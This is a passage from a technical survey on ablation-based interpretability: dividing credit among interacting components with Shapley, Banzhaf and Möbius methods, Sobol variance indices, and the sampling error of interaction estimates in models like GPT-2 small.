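A single sweep is enough to exclude such leftovers if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Language models don't generally satisfy this, since adding a component such as a negative name mover can reduce faithfulness. Hadad and colleagues show that faithfulness is monotonic under certain stricter tests, which require the circuit to match the network over a continuous range of inputs and replacement activations. Proving that a circuit passes these tests is slow even for small image classifiers. On one benchmark, certifying a circuit over the range of inputs alone took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for testing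 it on sampled inputs.

Pruning can miss backup components even if a network is monotonic. The OR network is monotonic, but pruning returns only one of its two components. Detecting the backup requires ablating both together.

### Assumptions that reduce the cost

Every method that needs a practical number of measurements assumes something about v that rules out most possibilities. A common assumption is that only a few interactions are large. Kang and colleagues show that roughly K × n measurements can be enough if K Möbius coefficients are non-zero and scattered at random. Butler and colleagues also assume that when a set of components has a large interaction, its subsets do too. Their method did worse on artificial functions that lacked this pattern.

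Another assumption is that each interaction involves only a few components. If no interactions above order two matter, the 10,441 measurements for GPT-2 small's heads determine the loss after ablating any set of heads, including all 144 at once. A researcher can test this assumption by ablating some larger sets and comparing the losses with the predictions, a test that the three-component OR network would fail.

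If v changes smoothly as activations move away from their original values, derivatives at the intact model can replace many separate ablations. This works poorly when a backup component takes over only past a threshold. In the OR network, the output is flat around the intact state, so the derivatives are zero there.

Finally, researchers can use coarser components, such as whole layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers, which form only 2,016 pairs, or about an hour of work at the speed above. However, researchers then can't measure interactions within a component. In GPT-2 small, the name movers L9H9 and L9H6 are in the same attention layer, so an experiment on whole layers could not show how they affect each other.

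## Dividing credit when effects do not add up

Suppose a researcher with an unlimited budget has measured all 2^n values of v. They can look up the result of any ablation, but a table with that many rows explains little, so they will probably want to condense it into one score per component. If the components interact, the table does not determine these scores until the researcher chooses a rule for dividing the credit.

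Each component in the two-component OR network scores 0 if the score is the loss from removing it from the full model, and 1 if the score is the gain from adding it to the empty model. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, gives each component 0.5. All three results follow correctly from the same four outputs.

More data can't settle how to divide the credit, because the output for every combination of components is already known. Each component alone gives an output of 1, and so do both together, so scores that reproduced every output would need a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 and a₁ + a₂ = 1, which is impossible. With n components there are n scores and 2^n − 1 such equations, one for each non-empty combination, and these have a solution only if the effects add up.

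### Averaging over the state of the other components

The marginal contribution of a component is the amount by which it raises v when it joins a set T of other intact components. There are 2^(n−1) such sets. If the component interacts with nothing, its contribution is the same in all of them, and any weighted average gives the same score. Otherwise, the score depends on how the average weights the sets.

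Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write two common rules in this form. For a set T of t components, the weights are:

Shapley: 1 / (n × C(n − 1, t))

Banzhaf: 1 / 2^(n−1)

In an OR network with three components, a component contributes 1 if both others are ablated and 0 in the other three cases. The Shapley rule weights the first case by 1/3, so each component scores 1/3. The Banzhaf rule weights all four cases equally, so each scores 1/4.

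There is a more intuitive way to compare the rules. Let p be the probability that each of the other components is intact, independently of the rest. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, describe how the Banzhaf rule amounts to setting p to 1/2, while the Shapley rule averages over all values of p from 0 to 1. Adding a component to the empty model corresponds to p = 0, and removing it from the full model to p = 1. In an OR network, a component matters only if all n − 1 others are ablated, which has probability (1 − p)^(n−1). Each component therefore scores:

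| Rule | p | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to the empty model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley | Average over 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/512 |
| Remove from the full model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a larger model, a head's Banzhaf value describes its effect when the model is badly damaged. The Banzhaf rule keeps each head intact with probability 1/2, so almost every mask of GPT-2 small's 144 heads leaves between 54 and 90 intact. The Shapley rule gives every number of intact heads the same total weight, so nearly complete models count for more than under the Banzhaf rule.

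The choice of rule can change which head ranks first. In the IOI task, restoring the name mover L9H9 had an effect of 2.575, and corrupting it had an effect of 0.294. For the S-inhibition head L8H6, the effects were −0.021 and 1.214. If a head and its bypass are the only two candidates, the Shapley and Banzhaf values both equal the average of the two effects, which is 1.43 for L9H9 and 0.60 for L8H6. L8H6 therefore ranks above L9H9 by the effect of corruption, but below it by Shapley or Banzhaf value.

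### The axioms behind each rule

Much of the appeal of the Shapley value comes from a uniqueness theorem. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, list the four properties that single it out:

- *Efficiency*: the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅).
- *Dummy*: a component that never changes the output scores 0.
- *Symmetry*: components with the same effect in every context have equal scores.
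- *Linearity*: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

In an OR network, symmetry makes the scores equal and efficiency makes them sum to 1, so each must be 1/n. The other three rules in the table satisfy dummy, symmetry and linearity, but not efficiency. With three components, for example, the Banzhaf scores sum to 3/4 instead of 1.

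The Banzhaf value instead satisfies *2-efficiency*, which means that merging two components into one gives the merged component the sum of their scores. Merging two components of the three-component OR leaves a two-component OR, in which the merged component scores 1/2 under either rule. This equals the sum of the two original Banzhaf scores (1/4 each) but not the sum of the two Shapley scores (1/3 each). Scoring whole layers instead of individual heads can therefore change the total Shapley credit assigned to a layer's heads, even though the network is the same. Under both rules, the merger also raises the third component's score to 1/2.

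Many ways of dividing credit satisfy efficiency. For example, one can restore the components in a fixed order and credit each with the increase it brings. These credits always add up to the total, and in the OR network the first component gets 1 and the others get 0. The Shapley value averages the credits over all orders with equal weight, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that averaging with any other distribution over orders also satisfies efficiency. Symmetry rules out a fixed order, but a researcher who thinks of earlier layers as coming first might reasonably give up symmetry. There is little reason to require efficiency if the aim isn't to divide up a total.

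### Möbius and Fourier expansions

Instead of condensing the table, we can rewrite it with one coefficient for every subset. This loses no information, and most of the coefficients may turn out to be zero.

The Möbius expansion builds v up from the empty model. The coefficient a(T) enters the output only when every member of T is intact, as in an AND gate:

v(S) = sum of a(T) over all subsets T of S

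a(S) = sum of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T) over all subsets T of S

Here |S| is the number of components in S. Kang and colleagues illustrate the coefficients with a model that rates the sentiment of the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative coefficient, but the pair has a strongly positive one. Deleting "never" removes every term that contains it, and the score drops from +0.98 to −0.96.

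The Fourier expansion uses parity (XOR) functions, which depend on whether the number of intact components in a set is even or odd. Butler and colleagues define it as:

v(S) = sum of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T) over all sets T

F(T) = (1 / 2^n) × sum of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × v(S) over all sets S

S ∩ T is the set of components that S and T share. Once the basis is fixed, each expansion is unique, because 2^n independent equations determine 2^n coefficients. For the two-component OR network, the coefficients are:

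| Set | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 3/4 |
| {1} | 1 | −1/4 |
| {2} | 1 | −1/4 |
| {1, 2} | −1 | −1/4 |

To convert between the two, let x be 1 for an intact component and 0 for an ablated one. Then (−1)^x equals 1 − 2x. Substituting this into each parity function and multiplying out gives:

a(S) = (−2)^|S| × sum of F(T) over all T that contain S

F(S) = (−1)^|S| × sum of a(T) / 2^|T| over all T that contain S

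In the example, a(1, 2) = 4 × (−1/4) = −1. The factor (−2)^|S| also magnifies errors, so an error in a Fourier coefficient of order five becomes 32 times as large in the Möbius coefficient of the same set.

The four scoring rules differ in the fraction of the Möbius coefficient a(S) they give component i for each set S that contains i. Kang and colleagues give the fraction as 1/|S| for the Shapley value, which splits each coefficient equally among the members of S, and 1/2^(|S|−1) for the Banzhaf value. The score from adding i to the empty model includes only a(i), while the score from removing i from the full model includes the full coefficient of every set that contains i. In the three-component OR network, single components have a coefficient of 1, pairs −1 and the triple 1, so the Shapley value is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3. The Banzhaf value also equals −2 times the component's own Fourier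 coefficient.

### "Sparse" is relative to a basis

Each expansion is unique, but nothing in the data forces a researcher to use AND or XOR as the building block. Excess joint effects, for instance, are the coefficients of an OR expansion. By inclusion-exclusion, the loss from ablating a set is the sum of excess(T) over all its non-empty subsets T. Each excess(T) is therefore missing from the output only when all of T is ablated:

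v(S) = v(∅) + sum of excess(T) over all T with at least one member in S

An OR over n components has a single non-zero term in this basis, excess(N) = 1. In the Möbius basis it has 2^n − 1, because every non-empty subset has a coefficient of +1 or −1. With 20 components that is 1,048,575 coefficients for a network that one sentence can describe. The number of non-zero coefficients for four simple networks is:

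| Network with n components | Möbius (AND) basis | OR basis | Fourier (XOR) basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 2^n − 1 | 2^n |
| OR | 2^n − 1 | 1 | 2^n |
| XOR | 2^n − 1 | 2^n − 1 | 2 |
| ADDER | n | n | n + 1 |

A claim that a model has only a few interactions is therefore incomplete without a stated basis. If a researcher mixes AND and OR terms, the expansion is no longer unique.

The claim that interactions are low-degree is more robust, because the highest order with a non-zero coefficient is the same in all three bases. A term of order k in one basis becomes at most 2^k terms in another, so if v has 50 non-zero coefficients in one basis, all of order three or less, it has at most 400 in either of the others. The choice of basis matters most when many components can substitute for one another or all depend on one another.

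Small coefficients can also be important. In the Fourier expansion of a ten-component OR, every coefficient except the constant has a size of 1/1,024. A method that kept only the large coefficients would drop all of these and be badly wrong on just one of the 1,024 masks, but that is the mask on which the behaviour disappears.

### Interaction indices

Researchers often want scores for single components and pairs, but not for all 2^n subsets. They choose a maximum order, usually two, and an interaction index determines how to handle interactions above that order. The usual indices build on the quantity v(T, i, j) − v(T, i) − v(T, j) + v(T), where T is a set of other intact components. This quantity is positive when i and j depend on each other, whereas the excess joint effect uses the opposite sign convention.

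The four axioms above no longer single out one index once pairs have scores too, so each proposal adds a requirement of its own. Tsai and colleagues compare the results:

- The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices average a pair's interaction over the states of the other components. They ignore the chosen maximum order, so a three-way interaction contributes to the scores of its single members and again to those of its pairs.
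- The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, introduced, uses the exact Möbius coefficients below the maximum order. It divides every higher-order interaction equally among its subsets of the maximum order.
- Faith-Shap fits the best approximation to v that uses terms only up to the maximum order, and requires it to be exact for the empty and full models. Higher-order interactions therefore affect the scores at every level.

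The table applies the indices to an AND of three components and to an example from Tsai and colleagues. In that example, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. With two or more people, the output is 1 unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair because people sometimes fail to cooperate.

| Index | AND: each component | AND: each pair | Team: each person | Team: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
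| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.51 | −0.113 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 0.95 | −0.091 |

In the AND network, the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores each sum to 1, the output of the full model. The Shapley interaction scores sum to 2.5 and the Banzhaf scores to 2.25. The Faith-Shap scores for single components are negative because they offset the three pair scores, which sum to 1.5, to bring the total to 1. They don't mean that the components do harm.

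In the team example, the indices disagree even on whether two people help or hinder each other. Tsai and colleagues argue that the sensible scores are about 1 per person and −0.1 per pair, and Faith-Shap comes close to these. Their argument is good if the scores are meant to predict the output of teams of most sizes. But the Shapley-Taylor index reflects the fact that a person working alone achieves nothing, and its positive pair score reflects the need for a second person.

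Much of the disagreement over pairs comes from how the indices weight p, the probability that each other component is kept. The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction evenly over p, and the Banzhaf index measures it only at p = 1/2. With a maximum order of two, Shapley-Taylor uses weights of 2(1 − p), which are largest for mostly ablated models, while Faith-Shap uses 6p(1 − p), which is largest for half-ablated ones. None of the four concentrates its weight on nearly intact models, which most ablation experiments study.

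Averaging can also cancel out interactions of opposite sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority function, which for three components outputs 1 if at least two are intact. When the third component is ablated, the output is 1 only if both of the others are intact, so their interaction is +1; when the third is intact, either of the others is enough, so their interaction is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0 for every pair, which the authors find unintuitive in a network whose output depends on pairs. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3, but doesn't show the change of sign either.

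If v has no interactions above order two, all four indices give a pair the same score, its Möbius coefficient. Disagreement between two indices is therefore a sign of higher-order interactions. Indices can also agree when higher-order interactions are present, as in the AND network, where three of them give a score of 1/2.

### What additive scores cannot reveal

Several theorems make the limits of single-component scores precise. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model's output responds to small changes in one input feature, for instance whether it rises or falls. The user sees only the feature's score. Their main theorem has four premises:

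- The scores are *complete*: they sum to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. This is efficiency under another name.
- The scores are *linear*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
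- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Therefore, no test based on the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the current value fixed and changes the function farther from that value. Under the first two premises, this changes the score, so a function that rises near the current value and one that falls there can have the same score.

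Such functions might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Two popular complete and linear methods, SHAP (based on Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients, performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to ablation, because a component is either intact or ablated, with no values in between, which violates the third premise. It becomes relevant when a researcher uses ablation scores to predict the effect of amplifying a head by, for example, 10%. For on-off questions, a simpler argument is enough. The components of the three-component AND, OR and ADDER networks all have Shapley values of 1/3, but removing one component lowers the output by 1, 0 and 1/3 respectively. A Shapley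 value therefore doesn't determine what happens when its component is removed.

Kumar and colleagues measure how much information the Shapley values leave out. For each component, they fit a separate value function as closely as possible to the component's marginal contributions in every context. The remaining mismatch is the *Shapley residual*. They assume only that v is defined on every subset, and show that all the residuals are zero exactly when the effects add up. In the two-component networks, each component's residual has length 0 for the ADDER and 0.5 for both the OR and the AND, whose residuals have opposite signs.

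One example is a model that predicts whether an office is occupied. A light reading of 320 raises the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour is unknown, but lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known to be 10. These effects nearly cancel, so the Shapley value of the light reading is close to zero, but the large residual indicates that the reading still matters. Computing residuals requires all 2^n values of v, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 components.

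*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) instead assumes that equally good models can rely on correlated features to different degrees. It proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This matters to someone who wants one ranking of heads to hold across several training runs, but it does not settle how to score the components of a single fixed network.

### Matching the score to the question

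None of this makes the scores meaningless. Each is the correct answer to some counterfactual question, and the trouble starts when researchers use it to answer another. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. For ablation, the main questions are:

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| What does the model lose if only this component fails? | The loss from ablating it alone |
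| What can this component do without the other candidates? | The gain from adding it to the empty model |
| What does it contribute on average if each other component is intact with probability 1/2? | Banzhaf value |
| What does it add on average if components return in random order? | Shapley value |
| Which scores for single components and pairs best predict other ablations? | Faith-Shap, or a fit weighted towards the ablations of interest |
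| Can the model do without these ten components? | The loss from ablating all ten together |

Answering the first, second or last question takes only two values of v. The others involve averages over many subsets, which researchers must estimate by sampling in any large model. Direct queries can also take many evaluations if the question covers a wide range of cases. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for a detection rate above 90%, even assuming that the output cannot change faster than the input.

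## Using Sobol indices to measure the total amount of interaction

Before looking for the sets of components that interact, a researcher can estimate how much of the model's behaviour depends on interactions. If only 2% does, single-component scores may be good enough, but if 60% does, they probably aren't, and a search for the interacting sets is easier to justify. People who build computer simulations with many uncertain inputs have long asked the same question. They answer it with global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the inputs at random and divides the variance of the output among the inputs and their combinations.

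*Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) traces the idea to the analysis of variance (ANOVA), which Fisher and Mackenzie introduced in 1923 for designed experiments and Hoeffding extended to general functions in 1948. Ilya Sobol' later found a way to estimate the shares of variance directly from runs of the model. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001), he calls this algorithm, rather than the indices, the main breakthrough.

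### Splitting the variance

Suppose each component is intact with probability p, independently of the others. The output v then varies from mask to mask, with some variance V. The functional ANOVA writes v as its overall mean plus one term for every set of components:

- The term for component i is the mean of v given the state of i, minus the overall mean.
- The term for the pair i and j is the mean of v given both states, minus the two single terms and the overall mean.
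- The term for a larger set is the mean given all its states, minus the terms of all its smaller subsets.

Each term averages to zero over the state of any one of its components. Two different sets always differ in at least one component, and averaging over that component's state makes the product of their terms zero. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

V = sum of V(T) over all non-empty sets T

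This step needs the components' states to be independent. If p is 1/2, so that a fair coin decides each state, V(T) is the squared Fourier coefficient F(T)². For any p, the pieces for single components and pairs are:

V(i) = p(1 − p) × (mean contribution of i)²

V(i, j) = p²(1 − p)² × (mean interaction of i and j)²

The means are over the random states of the other components.

### First-order and total indices

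The first-order index of a component is the share of the variance that it explains alone. The total index, which Homma and Saltelli (1996) introduced in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, also includes every interaction that involves it:

first(i) = V(i) / V

total(i) = sum of V(T) / V over all sets T that contain i

The difference between component i's total-order and first-order indices is the share of the variance from interactions of any order that involve i. For the whole network, the share from interactions is 1 minus the sum of the first-order indices. Summing the differences would overestimate this share, because a pair's interaction is included in the differences for both its members.

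For components that are either intact or ablated, the gap has a simple meaning:

total(i) − first(i) = p(1 − p) × (variance of i's contribution across contexts) / V

The gap is zero only if the component contributes the same amount in every context. Unlike INT, which compares only two contexts, the gap uses squared deviations over all of them, so opposite influences cannot cancel out.

Sobol′ illustrates the indices with a product of eight factors, of which two vary a lot and six vary little. The first-order indices are 0.329 for each of the two important variables and 0.021 for each of the other six. All eight sum to 0.78, so interactions account for about 22% of the variance. Half of that comes from the interaction between the two important variables.

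### Estimating the indices by pick-and-freeze

Computing the indices from the definition would take all 2^n values of v. The pick-and-freeze method estimates them from pairs of masks that share some states ("frozen") and differ at random in the rest:

1. Draw two independent random masks, A and B, and measure v for each.
2. For each component i, make a hybrid mask that copies A except for the state of i, which comes from B. Measure v for the hybrid.
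3. Repeat this N times with new masks.
4. Estimate V from the outputs for the original masks.
5. For total(i), take half the mean squared difference between the outputs for A and the hybrid, and divide by V. Only the state of i was redrawn between these masks, so the difference includes everything that involves i.
6. For first(i), take the covariance between the outputs for B and the hybrid, and divide by V. These masks have only the state of i in common, so any correlation comes from i alone.

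Sobol′ proved that the squared-difference formula is at least as precise as a product formula for total indices, and that the reverse is true for first-order indices. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) also places the squared-difference formula, usually credited to Jansen, among the most accurate.

Each repetition takes n + 2 measurements, so N repetitions take N(n + 2). For GPT-2 small's 144 heads and N = 1,000, that is 146,000 measurements, 14 times as many as testing every pair. But the indices cover interactions of every order, and the number of measurements grows only in proportion to n. At 1.7 seconds per mask, estimating the indices for all the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 years on one GPU (or nine days on 1,000), compared with 5,700 years on one GPU for testing every pair.

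If the masks are on-off and set by fair coin flips, A and B agree on any given component half the time. When they agree, the hybrid for that component is identical to A and needs no new run, which reduces the 146,000 measurements to about 74,000.

Pick-and-freeze can also estimate the interaction of every pair. This requires a second set of hybrids, which copy B except for one state from A. A hybrid of A with i's state from B and a hybrid of B with j's state from A share only the states of i and j, so their covariance gives V(i) + V(j) + V(i, j). Owen credits this design to Saltelli. It requires N(2n + 2) measurements, or 290 per repetition for 144 heads.

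A researcher who wants only the overall interaction share does not need the hybrids. Sobol′ shows that leaving out all terms above a given order causes an error equal to those terms' share of the variance. With independent masks, the best additive model of v therefore has an R² equal to the sum of the first-order indices, and 1 − R² is the interaction share. For 144 heads, an ordinary linear regression on a few thousand random masks gives a reasonable estimate, as long as the researcher computes R² on held-out masks.

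### The share depends on the masks

In the two-component OR network, component 1 contributes 1 if component 2 is ablated and 0 otherwise, so its mean contribution is 1 − p. The interaction between the two is always −1 in the convention where synergy is positive. Putting these into the formulas gives:

| Quantity | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| V(1) and V(2), each | 0.0625 | 0.0009 |
| V(1, 2) | 0.0625 | 0.0081 |
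| V | 0.1875 | 0.0099 |
| First-order index of each component | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Total index of each component | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Interaction share | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The interaction share rises from 1/3 to about 0.82 between the columns, even though the network is the same. In general, the share is p / (2 − p). When most components are intact, ablating one usually changes nothing because the other is still there, and nearly all the variance comes from the rare masks that ablate both. The interaction share therefore depends on both the network and the mask distribution.

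The other small networks respond differently to p:

| Network | Share at p = 0.1 | Share at p = 0.5 | Share at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| AND | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| XOR | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| ADDER | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In GPT-2 small, fair-coin masks ablate about 72 heads. Masks with p = 0.9 ablate about 14, which leaves the model closer to the one people actually use. An interaction share measured with fair-coin masks is weak evidence about the share at p = 0.9. Researchers should report V as well as the share, because a large share of a tiny variance may not matter. With fair coins, a ten-component OR has an interaction share of 99%, but V is only 0.001.

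The table also shows that variance shares lose the sign of an interaction, because each piece of the variance is a square. At p = 0.5, the OR and AND networks have identical indices, although the OR network consists of backups and the AND network of components that only work together. A researcher who needs the sign can use a signed quantity, such as the Fourier coefficient of the pair.

Squaring also prevents positive and negative interactions from cancelling. In the three-component majority function, the Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair, but the interaction share with fair coins is 1/4, all from the three-way term.

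### Screening and effective dimension

No interaction involving component i can account for more than total(i) of the variance. A search for large interactions can therefore leave out components with small total indices, though not those that merely have small single-ablation effects. Both greedy searches failed on the network that outputs 1 whenever component 1 or 2 is intact and component 3 or 4 is intact. In that network, every component has a first-order index of 0.14 and a total index of 0.38 when each component is ablated with probability 1/2.

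*Morris screening*, which the statistician Max Morris proposed in 1991, gives a rougher answer with fewer measurements. It starts from a random mask and switches the components one at a time in random order. Each switch gives one *elementary effect*, the difference the component makes in that context. Ten such paths through 144 heads take 1,450 measurements and give ten elementary effects per head. A large mean indicates that the head matters, and a large standard deviation indicates that its effect depends on the other heads. With fair-coin masks, the square of that standard deviation is the variance in the formula for the gap, so Morris screening and the Sobol indices measure the same thing here. In the OR network, the elementary effects are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean and the standard deviation are 0.5.

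The *effective dimension* describes how many components the important interactions involve. Owen gives its usual definition as the order up to which the terms account for nearly all of the variance, typically 99%. It is hard to estimate, so he recommends the *mean dimension*, the average order of the terms weighted by their variance. This equals the sum of the total indices, because a term of order k contributes to the total indices of k components.

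The mean dimension, which is the sum of the total indices, is 1 if the effects are additive and 4/3 for the OR network with fair coins. It also limits the share of the variance that interactions can account for. If it is 1.03, interactions account for at most 3% of the variance, and those of order three or more for at most 1.5%. Such a result would support the assumption that interactions are low-degree, at least for masks drawn from the same distribution.

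### When the inputs are not independent

Researchers who draw the masks can make the states independent, but they don't always. For instance, if every mask ablates exactly 72 of 144 heads, each head is slightly more likely to be ablated when another is intact. Dependence is harder to avoid if the inputs are the components' natural activations, since these are all computed from the same prompt.

When inputs are dependent, the usual formulas can give non-zero interactions for a function that has none. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) analyzes the sum of two correlated normal variables. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the sum has variance 3. Each variable alone explains 2.25 of it, because knowing one also helps predict the other. The first-order indices therefore sum to 1.5, which makes the interaction share −0.5 even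 though the function only adds its inputs. The formulas also produce a non-zero pair term, and the variances of the three terms sum to 5.25 rather than 3.

If the inputs are dependent, there is more than one reasonable way to split the function. Hooker's generalised functional ANOVA, which builds on work by Stone, restores a unique split by requiring each term to be uncorrelated with the terms of its own subsets, though not with all the others. Owen and Prieur point out that the method requires every combination of inputs to be sufficiently likely, which fails even for correlated normal variables and for masks with a fixed number of ablations. They also note that it can assign negative importance to an input that has an effect, ranking it below one that has none.

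They prefer *Shapley effects*, which Song, Nelson and Staum advocate in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*. These treat the variance that a set of inputs explains as the value of a coalition, and use the Shapley rule to share V among the inputs. The effects are never negative and always sum to V. If the inputs are independent, each V(T) is split equally among the members of T, so a component's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices, as Owen had shown.

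However, Shapley effects are a poor substitute for measuring interaction, because they merge interactions with individual effects and give an input credit just for being correlated with another that affects the output. In Owen and Prieur's example, the output is just the first variable, but a second variable with a correlation of 0.8 to it receives 32% of the variance. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists other ways to handle dependent inputs, such as grouping them into blocks that are independent of each other. For ablation studies, the simplest solution is to draw independent masks.

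### Uses on neural networks

Most applications of Sobol indices to neural networks concern the networks' inputs. In 2021, Fel and colleagues used the indices to explain image classifiers by masking regions of an image at random and measuring how much each region contributed to the variance of the output. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) takes its definition of the indices from that work. Other papers from 2025 also study inputs. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* examines those of image classifiers, and *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* examines combinations of image augmentations.

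Sobol indices have rarely been applied to internal components. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) estimates first-order indices for the 10,696 weights of a small network and keeps 209 that stand out from the noise. The sum of these indices is too noisy to show how much of the variance comes from interactions. It is 0.96, which would leave 4% for interactions, but a stricter noise threshold lowers it to 0.90 and a more lenient one raises it to 1.14, even though a true sum cannot exceed 1. The paper warns against treating these sums as accurate estimates, though the ranking of weights may be useful.

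The most direct application to transformers is by Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*. They studied the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and varied the prompts instead of drawing masks. They replaced a layer's output at the final position with that layer's output on a similar prompt, and computed a total index from the squared change in the score. They also computed an index of the same form for zero ablation.

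On a factual-recall task, the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranked first of 24 layers by the replacement index, but only 9th to 13th by zero ablation and two other standard scores. In one example, replacing that layer's output with its output on another prompt moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from 1st place to 95th. This suggests that single-score methods can miss a layer that carries prompt-specific information. These results don't show how much the layers interact, because both indices are total indices and there is no first-order index to subtract from them.

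Guo and colleagues also prove that their replacement index can differ from a true Sobol index by an amount that grows with the dependence between the layers' activations. A true Sobol index cannot exceed 1, so they treat any replacement index above 1 as a warning. The replacement index exceeded 1 for 3 of the 72 combinations of layer and task in GPT-2 small, all in its first layers.

Butler and colleagues come closer to measuring an interaction share. Working with three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a time, they masked each attention head independently with probability 1/2 and fitted a simpler model to the results. They then grouped that model's squared Fourier coefficients into single-head effects, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. The share from interactions, especially those within a layer, was markedly larger in the deeper layers.

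These shares describe the fitted model, so they leave out any interactions that it failed to learn. The ablation method may also have added some, because after zeroing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate. Removing one head therefore amplifies the others in its layer, which creates interactions within the layer even if the heads' outputs just add up. The scaling was the same at every depth, so it doesn't obviously explain the trend, but repeating the measurement without it would show how much of the within-layer share the scaling causes.

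## Sampling error and statistical power

The formulas for excess joint effects and interaction indices assume that v(S) is known. In practice, researchers average v(S) over a limited set of prompts and an index over a limited set of masks, so a different sample would give a different result. The error is usually larger for interactions than for single effects, because an interaction is a difference between differences.

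### Where the error comes from

A trained network is deterministic, so running GPT-2 small twice on the same sentence with the same heads ablated gives the same logits apart from rounding. The main source of error is the choice of prompts. A researcher usually wants to know about all sentences of a certain type but tests only a few hundred, and the excess differs from sentence to sentence. There is no such error if the claim covers only the tested prompts, such as Butler and colleagues' 120 history questions. Prompts that share a template resemble each other, so a thousand sentences from ten templates may provide little evidence about an eleventh.

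Masks are a second source of sampling error, but only for some quantities. The excess of a particular pair in an otherwise intact model depends on four masks, and the researcher runs all of them. A Shapley or Banzhaf interaction index averages over every state of the other components, and a model with 144 heads has too many states to run, so the researcher has to sample them.

Rounding is usually the smallest source of error, but it can matter in large models, which often run in the 16-bit format bfloat16. In this format, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a difference of 0.1 between two logits of that size is rounded to either 0 or 0.125. Computing the final logits in 32-bit precision removes this error, but not the rounding in earlier layers.

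### Why noise doubles with each order

Written in terms of outputs, the excess joint effect of a pair is:

excess(i, j) = v(N without i) + v(N without j) − v(N) − v(N without i and j)

For k components, inclusion-exclusion gives a sum of 2^k outputs, half with a plus sign and half with a minus sign. Möbius coefficients have the same form. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for interactions between input variables, such as words or image regions.

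Suppose each output has an independent error with variance σ². The variances of independent errors add up whatever the signs, so:

variance of an order-k interaction = 2^k × σ²

The variance of the estimated effect is 2σ² for one component, 4σ² for a pair and 1,024σ² for ten components. Each additional component doubles the number of prompts needed for the same precision. Rounding errors accumulate in the same way. If both logits are between 16 and 32, rounding them to bfloat16 gives their difference an error with a standard deviation of about 0.05. For an interaction of order ten, the standard deviation grows to 1.6 logits on a single prompt.

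The errors are independent only if each mask has its own sample of prompts. Most studies run the same prompts under every mask, which usually reduces the noise. If a sentence has an unusually high logit difference in all four runs, it raises the plus and minus terms equally and cancels out. When every two outputs have the same correlation ρ across prompts, the variance becomes:

2^k × σ² × (1 − ρ)

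A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts the number of prompts needed to a tenth. Differences between prompts in how much a single head matters also cancel, provided they don't depend on the other head, leaving only the variation in the interaction itself. The researcher can measure this variation by computing the excess for each prompt. The standard error is the standard deviation of those values divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

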